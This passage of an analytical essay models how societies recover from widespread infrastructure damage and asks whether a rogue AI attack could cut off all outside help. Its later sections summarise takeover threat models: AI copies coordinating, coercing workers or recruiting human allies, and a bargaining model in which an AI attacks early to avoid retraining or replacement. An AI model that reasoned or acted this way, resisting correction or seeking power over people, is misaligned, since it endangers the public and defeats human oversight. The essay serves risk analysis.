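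Recovery is harder if the new damage also hits the stronger regions. An intact region would then need 4 of its 5 points for itself and could lend only 1. Sharing would still help if no more than three regions were at 40 percent. With four or more, the ten regions together would lose more capacity than they could rebuild, however they shared the work. In effect, the 80 percent threshold now applies to the average of all ten regions.

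### The assumptions behind the threshold

The threshold assumes that repair capacity falls at the same rate as everything else and that the amount of new damage stays the same however little is left to hit. If the attacker instead destroyed 4 percent of whatever remained each month, perhaps because targets became harder to find, repair would always slightly exceed damage. A region at 40 percent would then recover without help, though it would take more than seven years.

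Manual work also lowers the threshold, because people with shovels and timber can still repair roads when the power is off. If half of the 5 points came from manual work that did not depend on surviving industry, the threshold would fall from 80 to 60 percent. If two-thirds did, it would fall to 40 percent. North Vietnam's crews, who built bridge bypasses out of timber and stone, were closer to these cases than to the original model.

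Simpler technology can have the same effect. In a study that Hill reviews, Van Horn and Crain (1975) warned that factories were replacing pneumatic controls, which work by air pressure, with electronic ones that were much easier to damage in a nuclear attack and harder to produce afterwards. Miller and Stratton (1980) recommended an improvised unit for turning crude oil into diesel, which would restore fuel much sooner than rebuilding a refinery.

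Some bottlenecks could make the original model too optimistic. A region left with 40 percent of its industry may have none of the factories that make large transformers, or none of the special steel the transformers need. It would then have almost no capacity to repair a grid, however many other factories survived.

### Food production without electricity or industry

Modern farms need fertiliser, pesticides and diesel, and the industries that make these need electricity. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated how harvests would change if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. They modelled statistically how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary around the world with growing conditions and with inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, then cut the inputs in the model and calculated the new yields.

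In the first year, farmers ration their remaining stocks of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and yields fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks run out, the losses grow to between 35 and 48 percent. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75 percent, but most African countries lose much less because their farmers already use fewer industrial inputs.

The method compares places that use many inputs today with places that use few, which probably understates the initial shock. A farmer who has never had a tractor usually has draught animals or enough workers, but one whose tractor has just run out of diesel may have neither. Yield also measures only output per hectare, so the total harvest would fall further than yield if people could not plant or harvest as much land. Over several years, however, farmers could adapt by breeding animals, spreading manure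 and growing different crops.

Harvests this small would not necessarily cause mass starvation. Cassidy and colleagues (2013) calculated that people directly eat only 55 percent of the calories in the world's crops, while 36 percent goes to animals and the rest mostly to biofuel. If yields fell by 35 to 48 percent, and all crops did about as badly as these four, the world would still grow 52 to 65 percent of today's crop calories, which is roughly what people eat directly now. In principle, people could replace some of the missing meat and milk with grain that now feeds livestock.

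Someone would have to carry the grain from farms to cities with very little fuel. Jehn and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, used a network model of trade in the same four crops and found that most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports after a global loss of infrastructure. That estimate covers only the effect of smaller harvests. The losses would be larger if ports had no power, ships had no fuel, or governments banned exports to protect their own people.

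By these estimates, food production would fall sharply but not stop. The exchange between countryside and city, which Hirshleifer worried about, could break down before the harvests failed.

### Stockpiles and spare transformers

A stockpile can partly replace an outside patron because it holds goods made before the disaster. The world's cereal stocks equal roughly 30 percent of a year's use. They could cover a shortfall of 35 to 48 percent for about seven to ten months, or longer if people stopped feeding grain to animals. But China holds about half of the stocks, so many other countries would run out much sooner.

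Small preparations can sometimes make a large difference to recovery. According to Hill, Sobin estimated in the late 1960s that the American economy could support 151 million people after a heavy nuclear attack, and that investing another $295 million in a few key industries would have raised that to 200 million. Clark and his colleagues had recommended preparing by storing building materials and sheltering complete factories.

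In the ten-region model, a region at 40 percent that suffers 4 points of new damage a month needs a large stockpile to recover on its own. If it installs 5 points' worth of stored equipment each month, it returns to 80 percent in just over ten months, after which its own repairs are enough. That uses up stored equipment worth 51 percent of the region's full capacity, and few countries keep close to that much.

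Large power transformers are probably the hardest equipment to replace. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. The US Department of Energy reported lead times of 5 to 16 months in 2012. By mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, American buyers were waiting an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Those waits were with every factory working. China accounts for about 60 percent of the world's transformer production, according to Chinese industry figures, so damage to one country could remove most of the supply.

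If a large transformer lasts 40 years, factories must replace 2.5 percent of the world's stock each year and add perhaps another 3 percent to keep up with growing demand for electricity. By this rough estimate, they produce about 5.5 percent of the stock each year. If a disaster destroyed 60 percent of the world's large transformers but left the factories intact, replacing them would take about 11 years. If production fell in proportion to the surviving grid and recovered along with it, replacing them would take nearly 17 years.

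Emergency measures could shorten this a lot. Engineers could repair damaged units, factories could work extra shifts and use standard designs, and grid operators could supply hospitals and water pumps first. Still, output of 5.5 percent a year is less than half a percent a month, about a tenth of the repair rate in the ten-region model, so eighteen months is far too optimistic for this part of the system.

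Existing spares can go into service much faster. In a 2012 trial, an American team moved three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston, installed them and switched them on in less than a week. Ukraine also drew on stored equipment during its worst winter. But utilities generally decide how many spares to keep based on ordinary failures and local disasters. They can also share a reserve cheaply because they don't expect to need it at the same time, but in a general disaster they would.

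### Less damaged regions and islands

Few disasters would damage every region equally, and in the ten-region model a few strong regions can contribute a lot to recovery. A country that kept 90 percent of its industry could support its neighbours, but only if it were willing. When American weapons ran short in 1942 and again in 2026, the United States put its own needs first, even though its cities were not in ruins.

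Remote islands are the usual candidates for a refuge. Boyd and Wilson (2023), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter*, looked for island nations that could feed themselves after a severe loss of sunlight. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. New Zealand produces far more food than it needs, but Boyd and Wilson warn that its society could still break down quickly without trade, because it depends on imported fuel and manufactured parts. The country's only oil refinery closed in 2022.

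A small refuge might be able to preserve modern industry. The congressional report that Atomic Archive reproduces suggests that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances. New Zealand has about five million people, but favourable circumstances would include having the right machines and skills, and it imports most of its machinery.

An island could not feed the rest of the world either. Australia exports around 20 million tonnes of wheat in a normal year, enough to provide 2,100 calories a day to about 90 million people, or a little over 1 percent of humanity. Maintaining those exports would require fuel for Australian farmers and ships to carry the wheat.

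About 700 million people, most of them in Africa, have no electricity at home. Losing the grid would change their daily lives much less than it would change life in Tokyo or London, although many of them rely on imported grain, medicines and mobile phones. They could probably keep farming through a disaster that emptied the large cities. But most grow little more than they eat, so they could send little food to others. They also have no factories that could rebuild a power grid.

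## Whether an AI attack could leave humanity without a patron

The objection to the optimistic argument depends on two assumptions: that an AI could damage every region at about the same time, and that nobody outside the attack would be left to help. Either could be true without the other. An attack might reach every continent while people still had powerful AI systems working for them. Or it might miss half the world, but the governments there might be too frightened to send help.

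### The case that AI could defeat everyone

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that advanced AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if they tried to. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He sets aside the question of why they would want to.

His argument does not require an AI much cleverer than people. It starts from the fact that developing an AI system takes vastly more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposes that the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ calculations to train, and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. With as much computing as the training took, the developer could run copies for a total of:

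10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies working for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky thinks a workforce of this size with a shared aim could hire, persuade or threaten enough people to make up for its lack of bodies.

The number of copies depends heavily on his assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would be only three million. But whether humanity would have a patron depends more on his assumption that the AIs would cooperate with one another. He argues that if they did, people would not be helped by many companies and governments having their own AI, because all those systems would be on the same side. Otherwise, some might defend people.

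Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it. This is the central claim of their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, adds that once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, "humanity has essentially already lost". Yudkowsky and Soares reason that such a system would not make the clumsy mistakes that might give people a last chance to shut it down.

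If they are right, patrons would make little difference. Goldstein likewise excludes overwhelmingly powerful AI from his analysis of war, because theories of strategic conflict don't apply when the sides are as unequal as a human stepping on an ant-hill and the ants. Outside help can change the result only if the attacker is strong enough to threaten everyone but weak enough to be stopped. The history of bombed societies is relevant to attackers in that range. It can't refute a claim about superintelligence, which nobody has been able to test.

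Current systems seem to fall below that range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found them incapable of making humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. These are evidence that agents can behave dangerously without instructions, but not that they could hold territory or keep a power station running. The safety report came out early in the year, so it does not cover models released since.

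### Survival and control

Vermeer and his RAND colleagues were more hopeful, at least about extinction. Scientific American lists four things an AI would have to do to wipe out humanity: aim for extinction, control key physical systems, win people's help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

The size of the human population also makes extinction difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. It still counted pandemics as a plausible extinction threat, with communities that isolated themselves as the main obstacle. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report, which could neither establish that such an extinction was likely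 nor rule it out. The report also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, replied in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had set too high a threshold, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940. The dead were about 0.013 percent of the population, equivalent to about 1.1 million people worldwide today.

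Rotterdam shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but it is weak evidence of what bombing can do by itself. German troops had invaded the Netherlands four days earlier and were already fighting in the city, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch queen and her ministers continued the war from London with the country's navy, merchant ships and colonies, and Allied armies liberated the Netherlands in 1944 and 1945. Germany controlled the country for five years because it had beaten the Dutch army, and lost it because the Dutch had patrons. After a worldwide takeover, there might be no safe place from which a government could continue the war.

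People could also lose control without an attack. Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) describes a gradual loss of human agency that might feel like convenience, with no "clear, dramatic moment" to mark it. A potential patron would then have no obvious emergency to respond to.

### Rolling Thunder on a world scale

Bombing the whole world as heavily per person as the United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder would take about 460 times the tonnage. A common figure for the operation is 643,000 tons of bombs between 1965 and 1968, on a population of about 18 million. That is about 32 kilograms per person, assuming American tons of 907 kilograms. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, puts the world's population at 8.3 billion.

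The table multiplies two totals by that ratio. The cost is the CIA's estimate for air operations over North Vietnam in 1966.

| Measure | North Vietnam | Same rate for the whole world | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs, 1965–68 | 643,000 tons | About 300 million tons | The Allies dropped about 3.4 million tons in the Second World War |
| Direct cost, 1966 | $1.25 billion | About $575 billion, or nearly $6 trillion in today's money | Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024 |

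A worldwide Rolling Thunder would take about 300 million tons of bombs, nearly 90 times the weight the Allies dropped in the Second World War, and would cost about twice as much each year as all governments now spend on their armed forces. Some accounts give a higher tonnage for Rolling Thunder, which would raise the world total to about 400 million tons. North Vietnam withstood this rate of bombing for 44 months, so there is no reason to think that even 300 million tons would make humanity submit.

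Modern weapons hit their targets more often, so an attacker would need fewer tons of them. If they did the same damage with a hundredth of the weight, the world total would fall to 3 million tons, close to what the Allies dropped using the industry of several great powers. An AI would first have to gain control of forces and factories on that scale. Bombing everyone with conventional weapons therefore looks implausible for any attacker that doesn't already control much of the world's industry.

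Bomb tonnage is a poor guide to the damage other weapons could do. Roughly half the weight of an ordinary bomb is explosive, so Rolling Thunder used about 320,000 tons of explosive. One of the larger nuclear warheads in today's arsenals releases about as much energy. The effects are different, because a single explosion damages one area while the American bombs fell across a whole country for years. But more than 12,000 warheads exist, so the supply of explosive power doesn't limit the damage as a supply of ordinary bombs would.

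Disease and malicious software are even less comparable with bombs because they copy themselves. Bombing twice as many people at the same rate takes twice as many bombs, but a virus can spread to another country with no more effort from whoever released it. The World Health Organization received the first reports of Covid-19 on 31 December 2019 and declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, when the disease was in more than 100 countries. Even so, New Zealand kept most infections out for nearly two years, and factories around the world went on working.

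In June 2017, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire network, but a server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it beforehand. Its undamaged data made recovery much faster, and Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers in about ten days. A more capable attacker might not miss such a server, although the world has far more isolated computers than one company does.

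An attack would become a general disaster if it damaged new regions faster than intact ones could restore those already hit, even if it did not hit every region at once. Self-copying means of attack might be fast enough, but neither example shows that they could also cause lasting physical damage everywhere.

### States that an AI might spare

An AI might leave some countries alone because it needed their industry, had made a deal with their leaders, or could not reach them. Goldstein suggests that AI systems might first take power through a civil war in a weak state. Most of the world would then be undamaged, and other governments would have the means to help the AI's opponents and a strong reason to act before the AI grew stronger. This would be much like the historical cases, with many possible patrons.

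But a spared country might not send help. The AI could spare it on condition that it sent none. Governments may also keep supplies they expect to need. By April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports of medical supplies and other goods because of Covid-19. Most of them still had working industries and no enemy threatening them.

Some spared states might even supply the attacker, as neutral Sweden supplied Germany with iron ore. An AI with few factories of its own would need suppliers more than Germany did, and leaders who expected it to win might want to be on good terms with it. Karnofsky thinks AIs could win human allies with promises of good treatment as well as threats.

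The strongest states might be too busy defending themselves to help others. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) summarises four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for American national security and recommend a response. A real American government would probably also start with its own country's security, and it might give other countries only what it could spare, as it did with weapons in 1942.

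A contributor to a collection published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, describes a possible future in which some governments and companies keep control of their own AI systems but fail to protect their people from the pollution and wars that uncontrolled ones cause. They would want to resist, but would have little left to help anyone else.

Even a widespread AI attack would cut off outside help completely only if every state with something useful to send were badly damaged, intimidated, allied with the AI or fully occupied with its own defence. That would be hard to achieve, though an attacker could do it through a mixture of all four.

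### Loyal AI systems as a patron

AI systems that stayed on the human side could provide some of the help that patrons gave in the past. They could find weaknesses in software before the attacker did, plan repairs, and redesign scarce equipment so that ordinary workshops could make it. This help would be closer to the satellite images that Russia reportedly gave Iran than to the trucks and guns that China and the Soviet Union gave North Vietnam, because people would still need a factory to build, for example, a transformer that an AI had designed.

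These systems would probably have no sanctuary, because they would run in data centres on the same power grids as everything else under attack. In a general disaster, they would compete with hospitals and water pumps for scarce electricity.

AI systems on humanity's side might also not stay loyal. If people had five such systems, each with an independent 30 percent chance of joining the attacker, all five would join only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.3⁵). But developers train their systems in similar ways, so the same flaw could affect all of them. If there were a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw that turned every system against people, the risk of losing them all would be at least 10 percent, even with fifty systems. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with very different designs to make it harder for them to coordinate against people. This variety would also improve the odds that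 at least one stayed loyal.

A narrower system might be safer. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) compares three defences against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: specialised "tool AI", a global internet shutdown, and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which damage electronics. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of the three reliable. Even if tool AI failed to stop a rogue AI, it could still help keep water and power running.

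*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* quotes another RAND paper's more optimistic view of defence, that people can "design practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If such safeguards worked, they would also protect against people who used AI to attack, whatever the AI's own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that a superintelligence would find a way round anything people designed. The disagreement is partly about how much advantage intelligence gives over existing defences, and there is no direct evidence on that yet.

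### What the attacker itself depends on

An AI that attacks humanity also has supply problems, because people make its chips, repair the buildings that house them, and operate the power stations that supply their electricity. According to The Sociable, in the RAND report's pandemic scenario, the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

A disaster that hit every region would be dangerous for the attacking AI. If the AI wrecked every power grid, port and factory, it would lose its own electricity and spare parts. If it kept some regions working, those regions would have a surplus, and the important question would be who controlled that surplus, as it was in occupied Europe.

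However, an AI would need much less than humanity does. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. An AI could also keep running on existing chips for some time. If a tenth of them failed each year, half would still be working after about six and a half years. It could therefore attack before it was able to make chips, provided it learned to make them before the old ones ran out. That would be risky, because it would have to build an industry it had never run, possibly with much of the world in ruins.

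In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could avoid this gamble. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI with enough mines, factories and robots to maintain and expand itself if every human died. She thinks AI would reach this stage late in its development, but she and Lee disagree about how far away it is.

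| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be self-sufficient? | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years; 50 years is his middle estimate, and it may never happen |
| What holds humanoid robots back? | Mainly their software | Also their hands, energy use, durability and repair costs |
| How many people would an AI need before then? | Perhaps thousands, alongside millions of robots | Millions, perhaps hundreds of millions |
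| Could AI learn what skilled workers know but haven't written down? | Yes, through training and trial and error | Perhaps, but restarting the chip industry without its workers could take decades |

Cotra believes manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she and Lee agree that these are not very useful yet. She asks Lee to imagine that good robots existed and production doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, factories would make about 10 million robots in ten years, which might be enough for the "millions of bodies" she has in mind. But Lee thinks replacing people could take 100 million or a billion. At the same rate of growth, making 100 million would take more than 13 years and making a billion would take nearly 17, counting from when somebody had designed a good enough robot.

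Durability matters even more in this calculation. In the tenth year, factories would make about 5 million robots. If each broke down for good after a week, about 100,000 would be working at any time. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Robots could repair each other, but many would then be doing repairs when the AI needed them in mines and power stations.

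Lee argues from experience that machines can spread slowly even after they work. He once saw a company's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and expected them to become common. Six years later, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still far from everywhere. This weakens Cotra's ten-year forecast, though small profits may have held those robots back, and chip factories have much more money behind them. Cotra also thinks a very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule that out, but suspects it could take decades.

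Before AI becomes self-sufficient, it could use people to do physical work. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces at least ten years before robots could replace them. That would be an AI takeover with most of humanity still alive. The workers would have some power, because they could refuse to repair a turbine or deliver fuel. But an AI might coerce them, as Germany coerced many of its foreign workers.

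People would also struggle to cut off the AI's supplies without cutting off their own. Goldstein points out that data centres may stand inside cities, so attacking them could kill many civilians. Vermeer's other two options have a similar drawback, because people also depend on the internet and electronics. Deep News reports that the study expected catastrophic collateral damage. An AI with no sanctuary abroad could therefore have some protection as long as the people it was attacking were unwilling to destroy what they shared with it.

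### Restraint and the incentive to wait

In Vietnam, President Johnson limited the bombing because he feared what China might do. An AI attacking everyone at once would face no such outside power, but it might still hold back because war would destroy things it needed.

Goldstein explains this with a standard model of war. Suppose that two sides are competing for everything of value, that one side has a probability p of winning, and that fighting would destroy a fraction d of what they are competing for. The share that side can expect from war is:

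p × (1 − d)

An AI should prefer any reliable peace that gives it more than it can expect from war. Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of winning but depends on human industry, so that war would destroy 60 percent of what it values. Fighting would be worth 36 percent to it (0.9 × 0.4), so it would do better to accept a peaceful settlement that gives it half. If robots later took over its industry and war would destroy only 10 percent, fighting would be worth 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), and half would no longer be enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why dependence on people might restrain an AI only temporarily.

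People could foresee this, which creates what Goldstein calls a commitment problem. They could not trust an AI to keep an agreement once it no longer needed them, so they would have a reason to limit or attack it while they still could. The AI would have a reason to strike first. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of this kind of preventive attack.

Trade might make peace more valuable to both sides, and Goldstein suggests encouraging it by giving AI systems property and contract rights. This would work best while people could still make things that AI could not make more cheaply for itself. Uncertainty might also restrain a cautious AI, since nobody has fought a war between humans and AI before. But Goldstein expects uncertainty to make war more likely overall, because each side could overestimate its chances. People might overestimate theirs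 by assuming that AI will always obey.

Other AI systems might be the closest thing to an outside power. An AI badly damaged by a war with humanity could lose to a rival that had stayed out of it. The rival's threat to the attacking AI might protect people for a while, but the rival would not be their patron if it also had no interest in human welfare.

Waiting for self-sufficiency is also risky for the AI. Its developers could discover its plans, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and another AI could act first. An AI that expected to be replaced within a year could not wait ten years for robots. It might have to attack early, while it still depended on human power stations and chip factories and while more of the world was likely to be beyond its reach. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any disaster that serves as a warning to come from an AI much less capable than a superintelligence.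 Societies hit by such an early attack would have the best chance of finding a patron, because the attacker would be unable to strike everywhere and would need some human infrastructure to keep running.
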